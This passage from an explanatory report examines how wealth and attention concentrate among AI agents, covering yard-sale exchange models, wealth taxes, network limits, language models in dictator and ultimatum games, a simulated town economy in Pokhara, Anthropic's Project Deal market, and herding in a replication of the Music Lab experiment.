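| Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues | Yes, by colour | Yes, by choosing a partner | Discrimination by group, sometimes against its own |
| Johnson and colleagues (1999) | No | No | Sorting by behaviour |
| Mori and Johnson | No | No | Sorting by behaviour, partly due to prompts |
| Johnson (2026) | Only the outside code can | No | Sorting by a rule the designer added |

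The agents that favoured their own group did so by withholding help from outsiders. None of them had the option of taking a loss to harm an outsider, so these simulations are not evidence of outgroup hostility in that stronger sense.

Group favouritism therefore does not require human text, so finding it in a language model does not prove that the model copied it from people. But the simulated agents needed many generations or repeated encounters to develop it. Chen's language-model agents favoured their own group in a single decision, with only a group label and no history of interaction, so their bias must have come from training.

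## How wealth concentrates without greed

The simulated agents that favoured their own group had inherited or learned to do so, but wealth can concentrate without any inherited or learned preference. Physicists and mathematicians have built models in which identical agents trade at random, with no skill, strategy or wish to be rich. In some of these models, one agent ends up with everything.

### The yard-sale model

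Anirban Chakraborti proposed the best-known of these models in 2002. At each step, two agents picked at random meet. They stake a fixed fraction of what the poorer one owns, and a fair coin decides who wins the stake. If the poorer agent has x, the richer one has y and the fraction is b, the trade has two equally likely outcomes:

(x, y) → (x + bx, y − bx) or (x − bx, y + bx)

The transfer represents a pricing mistake, as when a buyer pays more for an old lamp than it is worth. The model leaves out the rest of the economy, including production and consumption, so total wealth never changes. Nobody can go broke in a single trade.

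The central result, the yard-sale theorem, is that one agent's share of total wealth approaches 100% with probability 1 (Börgers and Greengard, 2023, *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*). Each agent's chance of being that agent equals its starting share.

Because every coin toss is fair, each agent's expected wealth stays the same even as wealth concentrates. If 1,000 agents start with one coin each, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with all 1,000 coins, so each agent's expected wealth is still one coin.

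### Why winning half the time is not enough

The Pudding (2022), an online magazine, illustrates the model with a player who has $1,000 and stakes 20%. The player loses the first flip and has $800. The next stake is therefore only $160, so a win brings the total to $960. Winning first and losing second gives the same result, since each win multiplies the player's wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8:

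1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

After 50 wins and 50 losses, the player has 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of the original sum. This holds only if the player is the poorer of the two throughout, because otherwise the stake depends on the partner's wealth.

The average over all possible runs of 100 flips is still $1,000, because lucky runs pay so well. With 60 wins and 40 losses, the player would have about $7,500. But the player needs at least 56 wins to make a profit, and the chance of that is only about 14%.

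When two agents stake the same amount, the richer one risks a smaller share of its wealth. If one agent has $100 and the other has $900, a $20 stake is 20% of the first agent's wealth and 2.2% of the second's. The richer agent can lose many times in a row and still be richer.

Wealth can concentrate even when the odds slightly favor the poorer agent. *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (Scientific American, 2019), by the mathematician Bruce Boghosian, describes a coin-flip model in which the poorer agent gains 20% of its wealth when it wins and loses 17% when it loses. An agent with $100 gains an average of $1.50 on the next flip, but five wins and five losses leave it with $98.02. In a simulated population of 1,000, one agent still ends up with practically everything.

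Börgers and Greengard prove the theorem with a short calculation. Square each agent's share of the total and add up the squares. The sum is 1/n if all n agents hold the same amount and 1 if one agent holds everything. A trade with stake ω changes its expected value by

½[(x − ω)² + (y + ω)²] + ½[(x + ω)² + (y − ω)²] − x² − y² = 2ω²

Every trade therefore raises the expected sum, whoever takes part. Since the sum cannot exceed 1, the stakes must shrink towards zero. Each stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer trader's wealth, and any two agents can meet, so in the long run no two agents can both be rich.

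### Shrinking steps

Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, explains this more visually with two agents. One agent's wealth is a point on a line from owning nothing to owning everything, and each trade moves the point left or right. Under the yard-sale rule, the size of each step is proportional to the distance to the nearer end. The steps get shorter as the point approaches an end, so returning to the middle takes more of them.

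The steps depend on the rule. Wagner compares three rules, all with a fair coin. The middle column of the table shows the result at a rate of 20% when one agent has $100 and the other has $900.

| What the loser pays | Payment if the poorer / richer agent loses | Long-run result in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| A fraction of the pair's average wealth | $100 / $100 | Stable inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5 |
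| A fraction of the loser's own wealth | $20 / $180 | Stable inequality, because the rich have more to lose |
| A fraction of the poorer agent's wealth (yard sale) | $20 / $20 | One agent holds everything |

The agents are equally indifferent to money in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the rule.

### Taxes and advantages

A wealth tax of any size prevents one agent from owning everything if the revenue is shared equally. Suppose each agent pays a fraction χ of its wealth into a pot after every step, and the pot is divided equally among all n agents. Börgers and Greengard point out that every agent then always has at least χ/n of the total wealth. With a 1% tax, this minimum is only one hundredth of an equal share. How equal the population becomes depends on how fast the tax works compared with the trading, though even low rates steeply reduced the Gini coefficient in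 Wagner's simulations.

An income tax doesn't have this effect. Wagner defines income as the change in an agent's wealth over a round of trading. Taxing gains and refunding losses at the same rate makes every transfer smaller, which is equivalent to lowering the stakes, so wealth still concentrates, but more slowly.

An advantage for the richer agent makes wealth concentrate faster. If the richer agent wins with probability ½ + δ, each trade raises the expected sum of squares by an extra 4δω(y − x). Richer people may have such an advantage because they get cheaper loans or better advice.

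Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, combined the two forces. They made the richer agent's advantage proportional to the difference in wealth and added redistribution. Call the strength of the advantage ζ and the rate of redistribution from the wealthiest τ. If ζ is greater than τ, the richest agent's share of a very large economy settles at

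c = 1 − τ/ζ

With ζ at 0.05 and τ at 0.03, one agent ends up with 40% of all wealth. Raising τ to 0.05 removes this oligarch.

According to Boghosian's Scientific American article, a model with these two parameters matches American and European wealth data from 1989 to 2016 to within 1 to 2%. The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it is weak evidence that real fortunes arise this way, because each parameter stands in for many different taxes, subsidies and privileges, and models based on other mechanisms also produce realistic distributions.

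Wealth can concentrate without chance if the richer agent's advantage is strong enough. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (Bartolucci and Bauermann, 2026) describes a model in which the richer of two agents always wins, by an amount that depends on the difference between their holdings after each is raised to a power α. In the paper's example, agents start with holdings that differ by about 1%. At any moment, agents above a critical size grow and those below it shrink. The critical size rises as the smallest agents go bankrupt, so an agent that was once above it can later fall below it.

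The exponent α determines how fast this happens. If the advantage grows less than proportionally with wealth (α below 1), the critical size rises as a power of time. If it grows proportionally (α equal to 1), the critical size rises exponentially. If it grows more than proportionally (α above 1), a vanishing fraction of the agents holds all the wealth within a finite time.

Giving the poorer party an advantage can stop concentration, but only if the advantage is large enough. For a stake b, the poorer agent has to win more often than

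p* = −ln(1 − b) / [ln(1 + b) − ln(1 − b)]

This is Wagner's threshold, rewritten in terms of the stake. It is the win rate at which an agent's gains and losses cancel out over many trades. For a stake of 20%, the threshold is about 55%, so an economy in which the poorer party wins 53% of the time still ends up with a single owner.

### Who can trade with whom

The theorem assumes that any two agents can meet. Real traders deal mostly with neighbours, suppliers or acquaintances. Börgers and Greengard (2024), in *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases*, prove that wealth then concentrates locally, so that some agents are rich and everyone they trade with has nothing. Three of their simulations on the same network ended with two, three and four rich agents respectively, and in no run were any two rich agents directly linked.

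Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti (2025) explain in *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution* that two rich agents who can trade with each other will keep trading until one of them is ruined. The shape of the network therefore limits how many agents can stay rich. On a ring where each agent trades only with its two neighbours, rich and poor can alternate, so up to half can be rich. If half are rich and hold equal amounts, the Gini coefficient is 0.5. If everyone can trade with everyone, only one agent can stay rich, and the coefficient approaches 1.

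Between these extremes, Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti use an approximation for random networks in which any two agents have a link with probability p:

maximum number of rich agents ≈ 2 ln n / ln[1/(1 − p)]

For a town of 1,000 agents where half of all pairs can trade, this gives about 20. Letting every agent message every other agent may therefore make a town more unequal than restricting contact would, even with the same agents and exchange rule.

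### Unequal returns to capital

The yard-sale model has no investment, but in most economies wealth also earns a return, and some owners earn more than others. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) focuses on these unequal returns. It simulates 2,000 households for 600 periods while automation takes over a growing share of production. Households save part of their wages, own shares in the capital stock and earn different returns on them.

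Each household keeps 92% of its advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next, plus a new random change. If a household earns 5 percentage points more than average this year, it can expect to earn 4.6 points more next year and about 2.2 points more in ten years. Over time, the extra earnings add up to 62.5 points, enough to make the household nearly 1.9 times as rich as an average one that started with the same wealth. Households whose random changes keep being favorable become much richer still.

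Wossnig varied the dispersion of returns, measured by their standard deviation across households, in an economy without taxes.

| Dispersion of returns | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest 1% | Share of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

The middle value comes from estimates for real households. From a starting Gini coefficient of about 0.6, low dispersion made the simulated economy more equal, and high dispersion made it less equal. In a separate analysis that varied eight parameters at once, dispersion influenced the Gini coefficient most, followed by how long the differences in returns lasted.

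Unlike in the yard-sale model, one household never ends up owning everything in this economy. Wage earners keep buying shares, and each period poorer newcomers replace the 2% of households that die, which breaks up some fortunes.

Taxes had much the same effects as in the yard-sale model. A 1% wealth tax reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to about 0.19, while an income tax combined with a universal basic income only reduced it to about 0.58. Wossnig treats the wealth tax's effect as an upper bound, because in the simulation shares pass to the state without their price falling.

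Greed plays no explicit part here, since households follow fixed rules for spending and saving. But the term "unequal returns" doesn't identify a cause. Some households might earn more because they are lucky, better informed or more willing to take risks, and willingness to take risks is a preference. In a town run by a thousand copies of one model, something would also have to make returns differ, such as the agents' roles, locations or early experiences, whereas the yard-sale mechanism doesn't require such differences.

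### What a high Gini coefficient leaves open

A high Gini coefficient in an economy of AI agents is therefore not by itself evidence that the agents inherited greed from human text. With realistic returns and no taxes, Wossnig's households exceed the Gini threshold of 0.60 from Emergence World. Ten agents that traded under the yard-sale rule for long enough would approach a Gini coefficient of 0.9, the highest possible for ten agents, even if they tossed a coin for every decision.

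A low coefficient is equally ambiguous. Agents inclined to hoard may look egalitarian if a wealth tax keeps taking their gains, or if the experiment ends before differences have time to grow. The yard-sale theorem describes the long-run outcome, and there may be too few trades in a town that runs for two weeks to come close to it.

These mechanisms could also operate alongside a learned desire for money or a tendency to seek resources that comes from training for reward.

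### How preferences can still matter

The agents in these models can't influence how much they stake, whom they deal with or what taxes they pay. Real agents often can, so preferences they inherit from human text could affect how wealth is distributed.

Even the yard-sale rule arguably assumes some self-interest. If each loser paid a fraction of its own wealth, inequality would stay limited, but a rich agent would risk $180 to win $20. Wagner points out that no profit-seeking agent would agree to this. An agent that didn't care about profit might agree, so a population's attitude to money could determine which rule it trades under.

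Börgers and Greengard show that in a fair game, cautious agents, who choose smaller stakes, are exactly as likely as bold ones to end up owning everything. *Optimal risk in wealth exchange models* (2020) reports simulations in which bolder agents were more likely to end up with all the wealth. Börgers and Greengard's theorem rules this out for a fair game played until one agent owns everything, so the result may reflect runs that stopped before that point. If so, willingness to take risks could still influence who is rich in a short experiment.

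Limiting stakes can permanently reduce inequality when the rules also protect the poor. In *Limiting risk to reduce inequality*, Giordano, Cortés and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 agents, each with its own fixed limit on the fraction of its wealth it would risk, and then capped these limits. With a fair coin, the cap only delayed one agent ending up with everything. When the coin favoured the poorer agent, a lower cap permanently lowered the Gini coefficient. With mild protection, the agents that did best risked about 27% of their wealth, and those that risked much more usually lost it all.

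Language models differ widely in how much they bet. In the betting task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), DeepSeek and one of the GPT models bet around 90% of what they had, Claude bet more than 60%, and the most cautious model usually bet less than 30%. People raised their bets considerably when the odds improved, while the models adjusted theirs less.

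By Wagner's formula, the poorer party in a yard-sale economy must win about 58% of the time to prevent full concentration when the stake is 30%, and about 78% when it is 90%. If these habits carried over to an economy where the poorer party wins 60% of the time, wealth would stay spread among many cautious agents, but one owner would end up with all of it if the agents were bold. The bold agents need not be greedier, only less careful, and their betting habits could come from any stage of training.

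In *LLM Economist* (2025), language-model agents elect a planner each year to set taxes. In a society of three workers, two repeatedly put each other in office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In a society of 100, the leadership changed almost every year. The small society shows how agents' preferences can produce inequality through taxes instead of trade. It doesn't show that those preferences came from human text, because any two agents that put their own income first could find the same arrangement.

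Experiments can partly measure how much preferences affect outcomes under a given set of rules. In the market experiments in *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing only the rules of exchange shifted outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did. Both the rules and the model therefore matter, and a comparison that changes both at once can't separate their effects.

The rules that agents adopt may not reveal stable preferences either. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had language-model agents write laws for a shared fishery as computer code, test them and vote on them. When the fishery could not feed everyone, the agents readily drafted laws that removed members, but often voted those laws down. A single sentence of framing raised the rate at which agents removed themselves from 2.5% to 91%. If votes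 on a wealth tax are as sensitive to wording, a town of agents that rejects one might pass it if it were phrased differently.

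## How language models divide money and run economies

Language models may bring their own preferences to an economy, unlike the coin-tossing agents of the yard-sale model. To test this, researchers have given models money to divide and, more recently, whole economies to run.

### Splitting a sum

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Fear of a refusal can therefore motivate a generous offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game.

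*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses human averages from earlier research, in which people gave away about 28% of the money in the dictator game and offered about 40% in the ultimatum game.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, divide money in the dictator game. It used ten wordings of the task and repeated each one ten times. Most models tended to split the money evenly, and those that didn't usually gave away more than half, but Qwen 2.5 leaned towards keeping more. Trivial details also affected the split. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also grew more generous as the sum increased, whereas people grow less generous.

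Economists often describe such preferences with a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the outcome is worth this much to the first player:

x − α(y − x) if the player has less than the other

x − β(x − y) if the player has at least as much

The parameter α measures how much someone dislikes having less than others, and β measures how much they dislike having more. Typical estimates for people are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, so people object more to being behind than to being ahead.

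In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) found the reverse order in Gemma-7B, a small Google model that played both sides of the ultimatum game. Its β (0.542) was higher than its α (0.454).

When β is above 0.5, someone dividing 10 coins without fear of refusal does better to split them evenly than to keep everything. The even split is worth 5, and keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β, which is 7.5 with a β of 0.25 and 4.58 with Gemma's 0.542.

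Neither estimate is reliable, though. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. Accepting 1 coin out of 10 is worth 1 − 8α, which is positive only if α is below 0.125, so the α estimate of 0.454 is too high for the larger sums. Correcting it would make the reversal stronger. The β estimate may also be too high, which would weaken the reversal, because Corazzini and colleagues derived it from ultimatum offers, and a proposer may offer nearly half just to avoid a refusal. They attribute the model's tendencies to human language data but did not vary that data.

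### Punishing and judging

Gemma accepted unfair offers to itself, but four other models punished unfairness towards third parties more often than people did in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The study compared GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with 1,017 people. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could spend up to 9 of their own 10 points, depending on the trial, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

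People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. Cost generally deterred the models less than it deterred people, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people did. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment cost more.

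Models also set a stricter standard for their own share than people do. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the same problems that 150 people had answered. Each problem divided ten items among four pirates, and the participant, playing one of them, said whether their share was acceptable. In one comparison, people accepted 80% of shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% when they could see only their own items. When they could also see what the other pirates received, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. Most models, especially the stronger reasoners, rarely accepted a share if they valued another pirate's share more.

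In another version, participants knew how much each pirate valued the items and could swap shares. When a swap would benefit both sides, the models made it more than 80% of the time and people less than half the time. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, while a substantial fraction of people did.

### Ideals, or nothing to lose

The swap results are hard to reconcile with the dictator game results. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave away most of its money, but the later Gemini 2.5 Flash made selfish swaps more often than people did. Both the model version and the question differed between the two experiments. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that they mostly applied a standard of fairness when asked whether a share was acceptable. When asked whether to trade, they mostly considered their own gain, unless nobody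 had a share they would prefer.

The dictator game is easy to recognise as a question about fairness, and people agree on how much one should give, even though they don't give that amount. In the norms collected for *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), ratings rose as the dictator's gift increased to 5 units, then fell for gifts of 6 and 7, as expected if people consider an even split best. A model that gives half therefore behaves as people say one should, which supports the view that models copy professed ideals. The swaps suggest that models don't apply this ideal far beyond questions that call for it.

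Einwiller and colleagues list other explanations, including that a model may have no self-interest to overcome. A person playing the dictator in a laboratory takes home the money they keep, but a model has no use for money once the conversation ends. It therefore gives up nothing it could use when it gives away half, or spends 9 points out of 10 on a punishment. Chen's option to keep points only partly fixes this, because those points bought nothing either.

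Bin Tareaf tested whether models respond to payoffs by changing the rules of the ultimatum game. A player who refused an offer received 40 of the 100 points, so refusing earned more whenever the offer was below 40. A player following the usual human pattern would still accept many such offers. Of twelve open-weight models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold for accepting offers at 40. Two moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Most of these models were therefore not calculating what was best for them, so it would be wrong to read their choices as deliberate sacrifices.

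A model's first choices are also a poor guide to its later ones. In a game where four players repeatedly contribute to a shared pot, eight of eleven models began with contributions close to people's. People contribute less as the rounds go on, and no model's contributions ended at the level people's do.

### A simulated town in Nepal

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, where they had to deal with the results of earlier decisions. The agents worked shifts, bought food and paid one another, and some owned one of the 762 businesses and could set its prices and wages. Each agent had a wallet and a bank account. The software recorded every payment, and money could enter or leave the economy only through one account for tourists and one for the government.

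The researchers used 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks. Qwen3.8-27B made the agents' decisions in 73 of them. In the main comparison, the researchers changed only how many tourists arrived.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 2 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending, in rupees | 87,639 | 370,576 | 1,133,633 |
| Wages as a share of business revenue | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
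| Median wealth of agents, in rupees | 23,954 | 24,307 | 24,659 |
| Gini coefficient of agents' wealth | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

Between the lowest and highest levels of tourism, business revenue rose from 289,370 to 1,337,007 rupees, while wages rose only from 260,389 to 267,459. The wage share fell because businesses passed almost none of the extra revenue on as wages.

The Gini coefficient hardly changed, probably because an agent's wealth here includes only its wallet and bank balance, while the takings stayed in the businesses' own accounts. The wealth held by businesses rose from 9.8 million to 14.9 million rupees. Counting each business as part of its owner's wealth could make the busy town look much more unequal than the quiet one.

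Regmi and colleagues also tested what agents do with a windfall. One day into the run, they gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth, to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen simulated days later, 96.7% of the resulting wealth gap between these agents and the other 80 remained. The recipients had spent only about 200 rupees more than the others, or 4% of the grant, and this difference could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

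This could be hoarding, but an agent may also keep money because it has little to spend it on. The only buying tool that Regmi and colleagues name is for food, and an agent doesn't need more food because it has an extra 5,000 rupees.

### Starting wealth and fixed prices

The town's Gini coefficient of 0.67 mainly reflects the wealth the agents started with. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with their starting ranking. Only 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the distribution, compared with the 80% expected if the ranking had been reshuffled at random. Regmi and colleagues do not explain how they set the starting balances.

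Over a longer period, wealth became slightly less concentrated, the opposite of what happens under the yard-sale rule. In a single 26-week run, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to 0.643 by week 16 and then levelled off. Four 12-week runs ended at an average of 0.654.

A decline of this size doesn't require generosity. If every agent saves the same amount, the differences between agents stay the same while average wealth rises, so the Gini coefficient falls:

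new G = old G × (old average wealth / new average wealth)

Average wealth has to rise by only about 5% for the figure to fall from 0.674 to 0.643. In the two-week runs, agents earned about 2,600 rupees each in wages, and those without a grant spent about 1,900 after the day of the grant. Regular work and low spending could therefore produce the whole decline.

Prices hardly changed either. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run with about 28,000 tool calls and changed the prices of only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items. Nearly all trade took place at the prices the designers had chosen. Extra demand therefore raised the quantity sold but not the price, so residents didn't pay more for food as the tourists arrived. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the owners' inaction from the effect of the fixed starting menu. They suggest reminding owners that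 they can raise wages, but did not try it.

### What a town of scripted agents would do

Regmi and colleagues did not run the same town with simple programmed agents. That comparison matters because nearly all the change in business revenue came from tourists, whose numbers the researchers had set. Between the lowest and highest levels of tourism, revenue rose by about 1,048,000 rupees and tourist spending by about 1,046,000, so residents' purchases must have barely changed.

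Residents that followed a script, working fixed shifts, buying the same lunch every day and never changing a price, would produce similar results. More tourists would raise revenue and leave wages flat, so the wage share would fall, as it did with the language models. A scripted resident that received 5,000 rupees would keep all of it, which is close to the 96.7% that Regmi and colleagues measured. Without this baseline, it is impossible to tell how much the language models contributed to either result, let alone the text they learned from. Bin Tareaf's benchmark includes such a comparison, with 150 runs of simple rule-based players and 9,115 runs of language models.

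The choice of model did make some difference. Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in nine matched pairs of runs. The Gini coefficient rose by 5.8%, to about 0.71, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and 62% more agents moved between fifths of the distribution. Each difference had a p-value of 0.004, the lowest their test can give with nine pairs.

This could be due to tool failures rather than greed. The economic tools failed about twice as often with gpt-oss-20b, and failed purchases and work shifts will change the distribution of wealth whatever the model's preferences. Taking away the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on wealth, but with six pairs of runs, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

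Factions also had little chance to form in the town. About 97% of the Qwen agents' invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could join, but the agents kept sending invitations.

### Rich and poor groups

Chen combined groups and wealth in one experiment. Three groups of four agents started with 100 to 110, 50 to 60, and 0 to 10 points each, and every agent could see everyone's wealth. They then played ten rounds of the point-sharing game from Chen's other experiments. The poor group gained more than the rich group on 11 of 15 models, including gpt-5.6-sol, where it gained 123 points more.

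Inequality would have fallen even if the agents had ignored wealth. They received 1,200 new points over the rounds, nearly twice their starting total. An equal split of 100 points each would have lowered the Gini coefficient from about 0.40 to about 0.14. The evidence of redistribution is therefore that the poor gained more points than the rich, not that relative inequality fell.

The agents also gave up nothing by redistributing, because they could not keep any of the points in these rounds. In later decisions, when they could, the rich agents kept more for themselves. Rich agents also favoured their own group less than poor agents did. On gpt-4.1, rich agents gave their own group an average of 1.2 points more than the other group, while poor agents gave theirs 5.5 points more. If the same was true in the earlier rounds, group favouritism helped to reduce inequality, because poor agents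 gave more of their points to each other while rich agents split theirs more evenly between the groups.

These results depended on whether the agents could see the wealth figures. When Chen hid them, the agents no longer gave more to the poor, and their favouritism increased, from 4.0 to 6.7 points on gpt-4.1-mini. Publishing everyone's balance in a town of agents could therefore weaken the factions and help the poor.

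The poor agents mostly did not try to join the rich. Chen made 2,304 offers, giving every agent the chance to change groups for free. On eight models no agent accepted, and on six others at most 10% did. Agents kept the same wealth when they moved, so the only financial reason to move was the hope of larger gifts later. Agents that declined mostly said their group had been good to them.

### A live agent economy

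These economies were simulations that researchers could stop and restart. In *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, Lei and Lei (2026) studied AITRAP, a public platform that opened in October 2026. Its 22 agents, each running on a different language model, earn credits by extending one another's reasoning on shared problems.

On 19 October, the top four agents had 97.2% of the total activity score, which measures activity on the platform, not money. By 25 October, their share had fallen to 49.4%, although the top ten still had at least 92%. Between those dates, the platform introduced new tax bands, changed the rewards for several kinds of contribution and replaced a rule that made some agents prefer one kind of action.

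Lei and Lei also report a Gini coefficient of about 0.58 for the activity scores, but only for the period after these changes. It cannot describe the earlier period. If 4 of 22 agents have 97.2% of the total, the coefficient is lowest when those four are equal and the other 18 are equal too, and even then it is

0.972 − 4/22 ≈ 0.79

Lei and Lei do not attribute the drop in the top four's share to any single change, because the changes came so close together. Still, a shift this large within six days more likely came from the platform's rules and code than from anything the models learned in training.

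The platform's actual rules also differed slightly from those it had announced. It had promised a tenfold reward for extending long chains of reasoning. Lei and Lei checked 354 contributions that met the four main conditions in the code and found that only 36 had received the bonus. Most of the others did not receive it because no other agent had built on them. An agent that planned around the announcement would have expected the wrong reward, so its behaviour could look irrational or greedy to an observer who knew only the official rules. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created the platform and took part in it. Much of the data for the period is no longer available for others to check.

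### Unequal agents and unequal people

Inequality among agents can differ from inequality among the people who own them or rely on them. Suppose ten agents hold 10 coins each, so their Gini coefficient is 0. If one person owns nine of the agents and another owns the tenth, the two people hold 90 and 10 coins, and their Gini coefficient is 0.4. In a small example from AITRAP, the top four's share after the changes rose from 49.4% to 56.7% when Lei and Lei treated some of the seats as belonging to the same owner.

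Agents that own nothing themselves can also leave some people better off than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Each had a budget of $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then haggled on their behalf without consulting them again. In the real version of the market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

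Anthropic ran three more versions at the same time. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

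Across the four versions, each person averaged between five and six deals. At about $2.50 a deal, having the better agent was worth roughly $15 in a week, not counting the extra deals. Anthropic cautions that because the agents chose their own deals, the price estimates may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities as well as bargaining better.

People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily occur by chance.

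The gap seems to come more from the models' skill than from their instructions. Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on what they paid or, after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, on what they earned. An agent can therefore widen the gap between people without favouring anyone or pursuing interests of its own.

In this market, people got better or worse agents by chance, so the advantage was not tied to wealth. If stronger agents cost more, richer people would be more likely to have them every week. Their advantage would then resemble the lasting differences in returns that drove inequality among Wossnig's simulated households, even if every agent split the money evenly in a dictator game.

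## How attention concentrates among AI agents

Agents can accumulate attention, in the form of recommendations, upvotes and followers, as well as money. Attention tends to go to whoever already has some, a pattern sociologists call cumulative advantage. An early lead makes a song or a post easier to find and makes it look better, so more people choose it and the lead grows.

Attention can concentrate without human psychology. Suppose 48 songs start with one vote each, and each newcomer votes for a song with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. The voters have no taste in music, but the shares still become unequal and settle at an average Gini coefficient of about 0.49. Luck in the early votes decides which song wins. Some inequality of attention therefore comes from the interaction rules, and experiments can measure how much language models add to it by following popularity.

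### Songs with visible counts

In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were split into several "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal and harder to predict in these worlds than among the participants who chose independently.

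In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They used 12,960 agents per model and gave each an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs alone. Under "weak influence", agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. Under "strong influence", they saw the same counts, but with the most recommended songs listed first. Each condition was run in eight separate worlds of 720 agents, and every world started with no recommendations.

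The table shows the average Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of recommendations, with the increase over choosing alone in brackets.

| Population | Choosing alone | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.706 (+0.260) | 0.794 (+0.348) |
| 8 non-reasoning models | 0.395 | 0.737 (+0.342) | 0.838 (+0.443) |
| 5 reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 (+0.129) | 0.722 (+0.194) |
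| People (Music Lab) | 0.187 | (+0.153) | (+0.311) |

Music Lab tested weak and strong influence in two experiments, each with its own group choosing alone, so only the increases in inequality over that group are comparable. On average, visible counts raised inequality more among the models than among people, but this was due to the non-reasoning models. Among reasoning models, inequality rose less than among people.

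Before any counts were shown, the models' choices were also much more unequal than people's. This is probably because copies of one model have similar tastes, even when their prompts describe different listeners.

The Gini coefficient doesn't measure whether the winning songs are the ones agents would have chosen alone. With the small model Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998), while the choices of agents that chose alone barely predicted it (0.118). For people, the correlations were 0.723 and 0.557. People's later choices also corrected early accidents, moving popularity closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The models showed no consistent movement of this kind.

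Because the agents differed only in what they could see, the visible counts must have caused the increase in inequality. The agents followed the choices that the rules let them see. But they may not have learned this herding from human text, because an agent that can read only four of 48 songs has good reason to pick some that earlier readers recommended. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs, those who could see the songs' popularity chose more like agents choosing alone.

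The comparison with people is rough. The human participants heard music instead of reading lyrics, and chose how many songs to try. They also tended to pick songs near the top of a list however it was ordered, but most of the models did not. Part of the human increase under strong influence may therefore come from list position rather than popularity.

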